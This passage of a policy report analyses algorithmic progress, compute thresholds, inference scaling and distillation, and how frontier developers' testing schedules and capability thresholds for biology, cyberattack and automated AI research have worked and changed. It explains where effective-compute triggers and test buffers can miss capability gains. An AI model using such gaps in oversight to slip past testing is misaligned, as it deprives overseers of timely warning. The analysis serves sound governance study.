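where k is how much a model gains from extra compute and b is the quality of the method. To find k, they needed models that differed in compute but shared a training recipe. They had enough data for three families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each, and the average k was 0.168. They could then work out b for every model whose training compute they knew. Among the most capable models of their time, leaving out distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of

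e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The same formula can roughly estimate how much training compute and better methods each contribute. If training compute grows fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler estimate, it adds 0.168 × ln 4, or 0.23 units of capability a year. Better methods add 0.30. The total of 0.53 is close to the 0.55 units a year by which the best models actually improved.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain, mainly because k is uncertain. The LLaMA 2 family alone implies a fourfold gain each year, and LLaMA 3.1 implies a twentyfold gain. Including statistical error, the estimates range from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. They also assumed that methods improve at the same rate at every scale. They lacked the data to test this assumption, and Davidson's example contradicts it.

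Estimates also differ in what they include. An earlier study that Ho led, covering models from 2012 to 2023, measured only pretraining and found a gain of about threefold a year. The sixfold estimate is based on the benchmark scores of finished models, so it includes any gains from post-training.

### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Some estimates concern catching up, or how fast the compute needed for an existing ability falls. Researchers can observe this directly by finding the first model to reach a given score and then later models that reached it with less compute. Other estimates concern the frontier, or how much newer methods improve the results of the largest training runs. This is harder to measure because nobody trains a model with last year's methods and this year's compute for comparison.

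Matching an existing model is usually easier than getting there first, because the second developer knows the goal is reachable, can read what others have published and may be able to train on the first model's outputs. The apparent speed of progress also depends on how efficient the first model was. If its developer used a lot of compute to make up for poor methods, the next developer to reach the same score will seem to have made a huge advance in efficiency.

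Ho and colleagues got a higher figure, about a ninefold gain a year, when they tracked the models with the best methods at each date (the highest b) instead of the most capable models. Their estimates ranged from 3-fold to 40-fold.

To estimate how long a withheld ability will remain scarce, a developer needs to know how quickly others are catching up. The rate of progress at the frontier is more useful for judging what the developer's own next model might do.

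### How fast a compute threshold erodes

Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, which is also a threshold in some American AI laws. The table shows how much compute later developers would need for the same ability at three rates of progress: the older pretraining estimate, the central estimate of Ho and colleagues, and the figure from LLaMA 3.1 alone.

| Yearly gain | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after two years | Time for a tenfold fall |
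|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 20-fold | 5.0 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 9 months |

A thousand Nvidia A100 chips running at their rated speed would need about ten years to perform 10^26 operations, but only about 15 weeks to perform 2.8 × 10^24. Two years of sixfold annual progress would reduce the compute needed for the same ability from the first figure to the second. Many more organisations could then train a model with that ability, and a rule that still applied only above 10^26 FLOP would miss nearly all of them.

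The calculation assumes that the ability follows the general index, but the compute needed for a particular ability may fall faster or slower than that. The calculation may also overstate the fall in the later years, since methods that work best in very large runs save less compute in small ones. Using effective compute, which adjusts for better methods, can keep a threshold or a test schedule from going out of date, but the adjustment requires an estimate of the same uncertain rate.

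### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also takes computation, because the model attempts each problem many times and is then trained to make the steps in its successful attempts more likely. This computation counts toward training compute, but an outsider who applies the 6ND estimate to a model's pretraining data will miss it. Unlike pretraining, reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long calculations or at repairing software while its error in predicting ordinary text stays the same.

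In Anthropic's data, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were even further apart at about equal loss, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

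Ho and colleagues scored the three Claude models at 1.81, 1.97 and 2.22 on a scale they developed. Anthropic made this gain of 0.41 units in eight months. A developer that kept its methods fixed would have needed about 11 times as much training compute for the same gain, using their average value of k, or 8 to 30 times as much using the values from the separate LLaMA families.

Reinforcement learning probably does not account for all of the gain. Ho and colleagues used results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, so some of the gain came from extra computation during the test. These two effects are hard to separate because developers also use reinforcement learning to teach a model to make good use of a long chain of reasoning.

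### Computation during use

A model can use inference compute on one long attempt, in which it explores, checks its results and corrects mistakes, or on many shorter attempts, of which only one has to succeed. Evaluators usually limit the number of tokens a model may use, and the limit affects its score.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how success rates changed as it raised the token budget step by step. The tests, described in AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), used its own narrow hacking exercises and public benchmarks in software engineering, academic questions and healthcare.

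About 8% of the hacking exercises required budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and some required up to 50 million. On two software benchmarks, TerminalBench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions, a budget of up to 5 million tokens improved performance by about 22%. On HealthBench, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Extra computation seems to help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an attack, and that is often possible in hacking.

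Tasks that take a skilled person longer also take a model more tokens. AISI found this in 78 of its hacking exercises and in 211 of METR's software tasks. A task that takes a person a minute takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. A fixed token budget therefore rules out the longest tasks first. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to break through one of AISI's simulated networks, and no model did so with a budget below 30 million tokens.

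Measured time horizons depend heavily on the token budget. AISI estimated that, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the best current models complete hacking exercises about 2 hours long 80% of the time. With 50 million tokens, that length rose to about 14 hours. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones, so the budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. Across the past year's models, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

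These budgets are tiny compared with the computation used in training. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so generating 50 million tokens from a model with 100 billion active parameters takes about 10^19 FLOP. That is a ten-millionth of a 10^26 FLOP training run. A user can therefore greatly improve performance on a hard task with computation that would not noticeably change the training total.

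Testers cannot easily find the upper limit, either. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes models that stop improving at about the largest budget they used per task in training from models that keep improving beyond it. If the longest chains of reasoning in training had 100,000 tokens, only a model of the second type would do better with a million. Tillman puts early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 in the first group and thinks that developers began to produce the second only within the past year, perhaps only in some fields. Testers can miss a dangerous ability in a model of the second type if they use less compute than a determined attacker would.

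In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the effects of greater inference compute on governance depend on where developers use it. If they use it when customers run the model, strong performance becomes expensive for each task. The first models to match human experts would then cost a lot to run and have less immediate impact. Published or stolen weights would matter less, because their holders would still need many chips to get the best results. Rules based on training compute would lose much of their force. If developers instead use inference compute during training, and train the next model on the results, the effects are harder to predict and could include rapid self-improvement.

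AISI's results support Ord on training thresholds, but they are less reassuring about open weights. Running thousands of capable agents for months takes many chips, but a single attack may need only tens of millions of tokens, which a small group could afford. AISI also expects large budgets to become more accessible as the cost per token falls.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to reproduce answers or whole chains of reasoning written by a strong model, the teacher. The student does not have to find good solutions by trial and error, because the teacher has already found them.

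The *DeepSeek-R1* paper (2025) compares two ways of training the same model, Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion parameters and comes from the Chinese company Alibaba. DeepSeek, also a Chinese company, trained one copy with reinforcement learning and another on about 800,000 examples prepared with its much larger R1 model, a method called distillation. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the copy trained with reinforcement learning scored 47.0% and the distilled copy scored 72.6%.

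Distillation added very little to the second copy's training compute. Alibaba had pretrained the original model on 18 trillion tokens, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Even if each of the 800,000 examples had 10,000 tokens and DeepSeek trained on them twice, the additional training would take about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth as much. The second copy's total does not include the compute used to train R1. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate for this reason.

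A student model mostly acquires abilities that its teacher already has, so distillation does much more to help developers catch up than to advance the frontier. How quickly they catch up therefore depends partly on release decisions. If a developer keeps a strong model internal instead of hosting it for customers, competitors have to find another teacher or develop the abilities themselves.

### Anthropic's models below 10^26 FLOP

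Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, disclosed this in December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which also gives the pretraining losses of Anthropic's models. Radar Digital reports that Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms and considers the amount of training compute an insufficient guide to a model's capabilities.

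backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, that the figure reportedly includes reinforcement learning and that many of the models used considerably less than 10^26 FLOP. backslashN calls this very bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since a dangerous model might not need such a cluster.

Another user, Vladimir_Nesov, replied that "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 may have taken about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods developed since then cut the compute needed by a factor of about three, so a developer would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match it. These numbers are speculative, but a threshold should depend on how much compute the most dangerous models need rather than on what a typical model needs.

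Anthropic had expected training runs to grow. In March 2025, Willison (2025) reported that the company had said Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. Kaplan now thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

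### How compute still limits progress

Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. 机器之心 explains that developers need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. The training compute for one finished model doesn't include the failed runs and the small trials that led to its methods.

The size of one training run is a poor measure of a company's resources. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. If a chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, $10 billion buys about 7 × 10^27 FLOP. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would use between 1% and 2% of that, though much of the rest goes to serving customers.

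Better tools for researchers do not remove the limit. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering work at leading companies about 1.6 times as fast but speeds up overall AI progress by only 15% to 20%, partly because improving algorithms also requires compute for experiments. The sixfold yearly gain therefore depends partly on hardware. If the supply of chips stopped growing, methods would probably improve more slowly too, although developers elsewhere could keep adopting methods that others had already found.

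More compute also helps a developer whose methods stay the same. With the average k from Ho and colleagues, ten times the training compute adds 0.39 units of capability, or about eight months of progress at the frontier. A company with the best methods and the most chips can therefore stay ahead of one that has only copied its methods, even as the compute needed for any given ability keeps falling.

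## Testing schedules set by effective compute

Tests for dangerous abilities can take weeks, and a model may improve between rounds. In 2023 and 2024, three leading developers used the idea behind scaling laws to decide how long they could safely wait before testing again. Each planned to repeat the tests whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) had grown by a set factor.

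In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also promised to test every three months, to catch gains from better tools and from fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set a smaller factor three months later. OpenAI would test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in ability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled and after any major algorithmic breakthrough. The framework set no fixed calendar interval for tests, though the team in charge had to report to the company's leadership every month. In its own summary, quoted in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI made a narrower promise, mentioning the doubling only "during training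 runs".

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 had the largest compute interval among these schedules. The company aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

### Estimating effective compute

To estimate a new model's effective compute, a developer first trains models of several sizes with one fixed set of training methods, called the reference recipe. It scores each of them on the same metric, such as loss on a fixed collection of text, and fits a scaling curve to the results. It then scores the new model on that metric and uses the curve to estimate how much compute the reference recipe would have needed to reach the same score. Anthropic's rule required a new round of tests when that amount reached four times the figure for the last model tested.

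Changing only the balance between parameters and data, from Gopher's to Chinchilla's, reduces the compute needed to reach the same performance by a factor of 2.3. If that reduction stays the same at the larger size, a developer that makes this change would reach a fourfold increase in effective compute after raising its actual training compute only about 1.7 times.

Using the scaling curve to estimate effective compute from loss magnifies small errors in the loss. Under the refitted law, quadrupling Chinchilla's compute lowers the loss by only about 0.034, so an error of 0.01 in the loss would change the estimate by a factor of about 1.5. A developer can measure loss on a fixed text more precisely than that, but a change in the mix of training data could shift the loss by 0.01 without making the model any more or less dangerous.

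Heim and Koessler point out that effective compute tracks risk only as well as the measure used to estimate it. An estimate based on loss is about as far removed from real-world effects as plain training compute, though it appears closer. Benchmarks of particular abilities are more relevant to risk but less convenient to use. The result also depends on when in training the developer takes the measurement and which prompting techniques it allows.

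### The safety buffer

A model that passes one test just below a dangerous level could cross that level well before the next test. Anthropic therefore aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, meaning that a test should give a warning when the model had about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous.

If the dangerous level is at 100 units of effective compute, the alarm is at about 17. In the worst case, a model is just under 17 at one test and gives no warning. The next test comes after a fourfold increase, at about 67, and sets off the alarm while the model is still a third below the dangerous level. Anthropic made the buffer larger than the testing interval so that training could continue while the testers worked. The remaining factor, 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5, is how much effective compute can grow during that time. In general, the buffer has to satisfy

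buffer ≥ (growth between tests) × (growth during a test)

where growth is the factor by which effective compute increases. With a fourfold buffer and a fourfold interval, a model could reach the dangerous level on the day the test began.

The buffer is measured in compute but the alarm is set as a test score, so testers have to estimate what a model would score with a sixth of the compute at which it becomes dangerous. That requires a scaling law for the dangerous ability. Suppose that an attack has 20 steps and that a model counts as dangerous when it completes the attack half the time. It would then need a success rate of 96.6% on each step. If the error rate per step falls by a factor of 1.7 over a sixfold increase in effective compute, a model at the alarm point would complete the attack 30% of the time. If the error rate falls by a factor of 2.9, the model would complete it 12% of the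 time. Testers who expected the first case and set the alarm at 30% would, in the second case, have a buffer of about 2.4 instead of 6. That is less than the fourfold interval between tests, so the model could become dangerous before the next test.

The method therefore assumes that the dangerous ability grows steadily and at a known rate with effective compute over the last sixfold increase before the danger point. Nobody had established this for any dangerous ability when Anthropic chose the number. The company did warn that performance might not rise in step with compute during a run, and it promised to fine-tune partly trained models before testing them. For more dangerous levels, it suggested testing at every doubling and using a more conservative buffer.

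### How long an interval lasts

If training compute grows fourfold a year and better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result sixfold, effective compute grows 4 × 6 = 24-fold a year. The number of months it takes to grow by a factor m is

12 × ln(m) / ln(24)

A fourfold increase in effective compute takes about five months. The table gives the intervals for the three companies' factors at this rate. It also gives them for the lower and higher rates of improvement in methods suggested by Ho and colleagues' estimates and earlier work.

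| Yearly gain from methods | Yearly growth in effective compute | Twofold (OpenAI) | Fourfold (Anthropic) | Sixfold (Google DeepMind) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 12-fold | 3.3 months | 6.7 months | 8.7 months |
| 6-fold | 24-fold | 2.6 months | 5.2 months | 6.8 months |
| 20-fold | 80-fold | 1.9 months | 3.8 months | 4.9 months |

At all three rates, Anthropic would have reached its three-month limit before the fourfold increase in effective compute, so the time limit would usually have determined when the company tested. At 24-fold yearly growth, effective compute increases about 2.2-fold in three months, which is close to OpenAI's trigger.

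These intervals are averages across successive models, and compute grows much faster within a single training run. A run at constant speed will have used 1.5 times as much compute by day 30 as it had by day 20. If a test falls due on day 20, the testers have about 10 days before the model uses up the rest of the buffer, compared with more than six weeks at the average rate of 24-fold a year. A developer whose tests take longer than 10 days would have to pause the run or start testing earlier.

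### Revisions from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the factor of four but applied it to test results. Anthropic would first make a quick check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested in full. A model qualified if its results on automated tests in risky fields had improved by as much as a fourfold increase in effective compute would bring, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated since the last full assessment. The limit had previously been three months, which Anthropic later said had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods.

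Anthropic also changed its definition of effective compute. The 2023 definition covered improvements in both pretraining and fine-tuning. The 2024 definition compared only pretrained models, and Anthropic measured improvements made after pretraining by calendar time because it had no metric for them. Anthropic said that how to measure effective compute was an open research question and that it might replace the concept.

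The same revision removed the sixfold buffer because, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be. Testers would instead informally forecast how much the results might improve with further training and better elicitation before the next full round of testing. If a model came out just below a threshold, the official responsible for the policy could also halt further training before the usual fourfold increase.

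The old buffer would hardly have been large enough for the new six-month interval anyway. At 24-fold yearly growth, effective compute increases 4.9-fold in six months, which would have left about three weeks for the tests. At 80-fold yearly growth, it increases 8.9-fold in six months, which exceeds the buffer.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the July 2026 version has no compute multiple for testing. The company now publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including test results. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

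Anthropic's (2026) announcement of the rewrite described a problem that affects any testing schedule, though it did not mention effective compute. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high. More informative studies, such as a laboratory trial that Anthropic supported, took so long that stronger models were available before the studies ended. Testing more often does not solve this problem if the most informative test takes longer than the interval between tests.

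OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company changed its approach because advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs". OpenAI had therefore built a growing set of automated tests that could keep up, and its experts would carry out slower, deeper studies to check that those tests measured the right things. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties testing to the release of models, with tests during development and before deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on legal duties, keeps the Preparedness Framework in use and notes that it does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds.

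In February 2025, Google DeepMind also replaced its numerical trigger for testing, a sixfold increase in effective compute, with a commitment to test its most powerful models regularly.

### Judgement in place of a number

Outsiders can't easily check a trigger that depends on a company's judgement. Anthropic has promised that about once a year it will commission outside reviewers to check whether it followed its main procedures. They can establish whether a report came out on time, but Anthropic itself decides whether a model is significantly more capable than its predecessors. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund criticise the new transparency measures for still relying largely on self-reporting.

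Outsiders would also have had trouble checking the old trigger. Verifying an estimate of effective compute may require secret details of a developer's methods, and publishing the estimate could reveal how far those methods have advanced. For these reasons, and because there was no standard way to measure effective compute, Heim and Koessler advised against using it in regulation, though they considered it suitable for companies' internal use.

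The change has a more serious drawback if progress speeds up, because a calendar, unlike a compute trigger, does not make tests more frequent when models improve faster. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, for a ninefold increase in total. Anthropic points out that doubling the rate of progress would make this 81-fold. The growth between two reports six months apart would then rise from 3-fold to 9-fold, whereas a fourfold trigger would have shortened the interval between tests from 7.6 months to 3.8. Anthropic's separate analyses of stronger models can make up for this, but only if the company recognises in time that a model is much stronger.

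### Effective compute after reinforcement learning

A compute trigger works only if the measure it uses reflects the changes that make a model more dangerous, and pretraining loss no longer does so reliably. A trigger based on pretraining loss would have missed the improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Based on Ho and colleagues' figures, that improvement was equivalent to about an 11-fold increase in training compute, more than both the fourfold interval and the sixfold buffer. A three-month limit would have required two rounds of tests in the eight months between those models.

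A developer could use a capability score instead of loss, but the result would depend on which score it used. Even on a single index, the estimate for the Sonnet models ranges from 8-fold to 30-fold, depending on the reference models. A hacking benchmark might give a different figure, and a larger token budget would change that figure.

In some cases, effective compute may be undefined. If the reference recipe does not include reinforcement learning, its models may never learn to use a long chain of reasoning well. More pretraining might then never bring them up to the new model's score, so no amount of compute with the old recipe would be equivalent.

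Effective compute can be measured only for a particular test, token budget and reference recipe. A developer with a good enough test can skip the conversion to effective compute and use the test result itself to decide whether a fuller assessment is due. Anthropic's 2024 policy came close to this by relying on automated tests in risky fields, and OpenAI's automated tests can serve the same purpose. The developer still needs a buffer, because the tested ability can grow between tests.

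Models with open weights would need the largest buffer, because the developer cannot withdraw them and has to allow in advance for every improvement that other people might make. Anthropic's 2024 policy addressed a similar problem by requiring testers to leave room for improvements by someone who stole the model in the months after a test. Heim and Koessler cite research which found that post-training improvements can be worth a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. The upper figure is more than three times Anthropic's original buffer.

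## Capability thresholds as conditions for release

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards to a model or withhold it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which all once timed their tests by effective compute, use such thresholds in their current policies. A typical threshold describes a person and a task, such as a science graduate making a known biological weapon. Most do not mention a test score, so the company's staff have to judge from indirect evidence whether a model would make the task possible for that person.

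### From a test score to a release decision

To set a capability threshold, a developer identifies a way a model could cause great harm and describes the ability the model would need. Nobody can test that ability by making a weapon, so the developer picks safer tasks that draw on the same skills. Company experts compare the results with what they would expect from a model at the threshold. Executives then decide whether the model has reached it and whether the safeguards are good enough for release.

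These tests are better at ruling out an ability than at establishing it. A model that cannot answer textbook questions about growing viruses is unlikely to guide a novice through the laboratory work, but a model that answers them all might still be a poor guide. In the 2025 system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, OpenAI wrote that excelling at all of its hacking tests was necessary but not sufficient for reaching the company's threshold. (A system card is a developer's description of a new model's tests and safeguards.) Developers therefore sometimes act before they are sure. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached a weapons threshold.

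OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels. A model with High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could create unprecedented ones. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, notes that OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do at the Critical level.

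For each threshold, Anthropic's July 2026 policy sets out the company's own plans and stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone. They mostly ask a developer for a strong argument that its model will not make catastrophe significantly more likely, rather than for specific controls. Anthropic's experts draft a risk report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. The board and the trust must approve the decision in advance if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks.

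Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose severe risks unless the company adds protections. The company first runs tests meant to give early warning, then carries out a broader assessment that ends in an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026 it added a second type of level, tracked capability levels, in some fields. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes the addition as welcome but the new governance section as thin, and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

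### Thresholds for biology and cyberattack

The table paraphrases the thresholds of Anthropic and OpenAI in the three fields that matter most for release.

| Field | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological and chemical weapons | Gives significant help to people with basic technical training | High: gives meaningful help to novices |
| Novel biological and chemical weapons | Replaces the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the work without people |
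| Cyberattack | No threshold | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws. Critical: does so against many hardened critical systems without human help |
| Automated AI research | Could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, probably because of automation | High: is worth a skilled mid-career engineer as assistant to every researcher. Critical: fully automates AI research |

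Anthropic defines its higher biology threshold more exactly in footnotes. It describes a team that has millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates from top programmes, but would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The weapon would have to be able to do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches the threshold if the team could use it in place of the specialist throughout the process, including design, testing and dispersal.

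Reaching either biology threshold does not oblige Anthropic to withhold a model. At the lower threshold, the company promises to maintain protections that include classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), exemptions for trusted users, and security for the model's weights. At the higher one, it promises to apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses and to advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats. Its recommendation for the industry goes further and would probably require security that can withstand most hacking operations by leading states.

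Anthropic has restricted biology more than its thresholds require. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes how the company releases each of its strongest models under two names. Fable has strict safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is the same model with fewer restrictions, and organisations must apply to use it. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

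Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the company also limits access to Mythos because of the model's hacking skills, even though its scaling policy has no threshold for cyberattack. The published thresholds therefore don't cover everything the company will restrict.

OpenAI has cyber thresholds, and its 2025 tests for them used hacking exercises, known flaws in web applications and simulated networks. A model at the High level needs security controls and, for release, safeguards against misuse. In August 2026, after a few days of test results and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in preparation, had reached the higher Critical level. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Under OpenAI's framework, a model at that level needs safeguards even before anyone has decided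 on a release.

### Automated AI research

A company can use an unreleased model to build stronger ones. Thresholds for automated AI research therefore cover internal use as well as release, and they depend more directly on forecasts than thresholds for biology or cyberattacks do.

Anthropic's threshold is met if a model could do the work of all the company's research scientists and research engineers for no more than about five times the cost. It is also met if the pace at which AI capabilities improve doubles. Anthropic compares that pace with both the pace it would have expected without significant help from AI and the fastest progress it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. For the doubling to count, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and progress must seem likely to accelerate further.

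*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how close the judgement has been. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR saw the unredacted report and calculated that its figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. METR thought the company might already have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned against that view. METR's later estimate was also about twofold, but it was too uncertain to show whether the acceleration was above or below two.

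On 9 November, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the safety threshold but that this assessment was uncertain. The next day, in a filing for its stock-market launch, Anthropic said that the company had met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the company based the second on its overall rate of progress and its forecast for future models.

Letting forecasts count makes sense because by the time benchmark scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind the stronger models is already finished. Anthropic acknowledged in its filings that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen, and the company redacted its forecasts for future models from what METR could publish. Zinner points out that the filing also does not specify which models Anthropic had in mind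 or how much acceleration it expected.

Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to a programme of work but does not by itself require a pause. The company plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, including misconduct by employees or AI systems. It also plans to do ambitious security research and systematically test how its models behave. Anthropic has a firm duty to delay only in certain cases, for example if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model and it cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

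### The biology judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

For several months, Anthropic had found its higher biology threshold hard to apply. In June 2026 it decided that Mythos 5 did not meet the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic also concluded, again with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 did not meet the threshold, and it released Fable 5.1 with the same biology safeguards as before.

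Much of the evidence for Mythos 5.2, in November, came from an exercise in which people with relevant expertise used the model on a research scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements. Graders then scored the resulting reports. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the system card.

Some results suggest that the model helped participants a great deal. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Participants had 16 hours, or about two working days, so the model would have made them about seven times as fast. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario.

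The main reason for thinking that the model could not replace a leading specialist was the quality of its work. No report from this exercise or earlier ones had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work. Spotting such mistakes is a large part of what a team would want a specialist for, and a team without one would probably have trouble doing it.

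Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but wants to know what result would have changed it. If Anthropic had set a cut-off in advance, such as a feasibility score of 6, outsiders could have seen how close the model came. Mowshowitz also doubts that this method would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

Another weakness is that the exercise lasted only 16 hours, while a well-funded team might work on the task for months. Participants also reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed to particular products and tools, not necessarily to the model. A determined team could have fixed these problems. The exercise is therefore better evidence of what the model adds in two days than of whether it could replace a specialist over a long project.

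The decision probably made little difference to ordinary users, since Anthropic already restricts biology in Fable. It mattered more for the vetted organisations that use Mythos with fewer restrictions and for how well the company must protect the weights from theft.

### Reasons for using capability thresholds

Capability thresholds have an advantage over compute thresholds because they are based on tests of what a model can do, which is more closely tied to harm than training compute is. Tests can detect abilities gained through reinforcement learning or distillation, which a model's training compute may barely reflect.

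A threshold written early also makes it harder for a company to find excuses later. Once a model is finished, with competitors close behind and customers waiting, executives have strong reasons to interpret doubtful results favourably. The practice has spread widely. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies whose policies address accountability, and eight of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, set out conditions for halting development.

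The third argument is that a promise to add safeguards only when a model becomes dangerous doesn't restrict the developer if that never happens. People who disagree about how soon it will happen can therefore support the same promise, whereas a fixed limit on training compute would restrict harmless models as well.

Studies with human experts are slow and expensive, and a company that cannot rule out a dangerous ability may restrict people who mean no harm before the model is known to have crossed a threshold. Anthropic's restrictions on Fable 5 affected biologists who wanted to use it for ordinary research, even though the company still judged that the model had not crossed the higher threshold.

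### Risk thresholds

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares capability thresholds with a more direct approach, risk thresholds, in which a company or regulator sets the likelihood it will tolerate for a given severity of harm. Aviation regulators, for example, accept a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems only if its probability is below about one in a billion per flight hour. For AI, a risk threshold might limit how much a model may increase the yearly chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage.

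A simple formula for the risk that a model adds in a year is

added risk = G × b × (p₁ − p₀)

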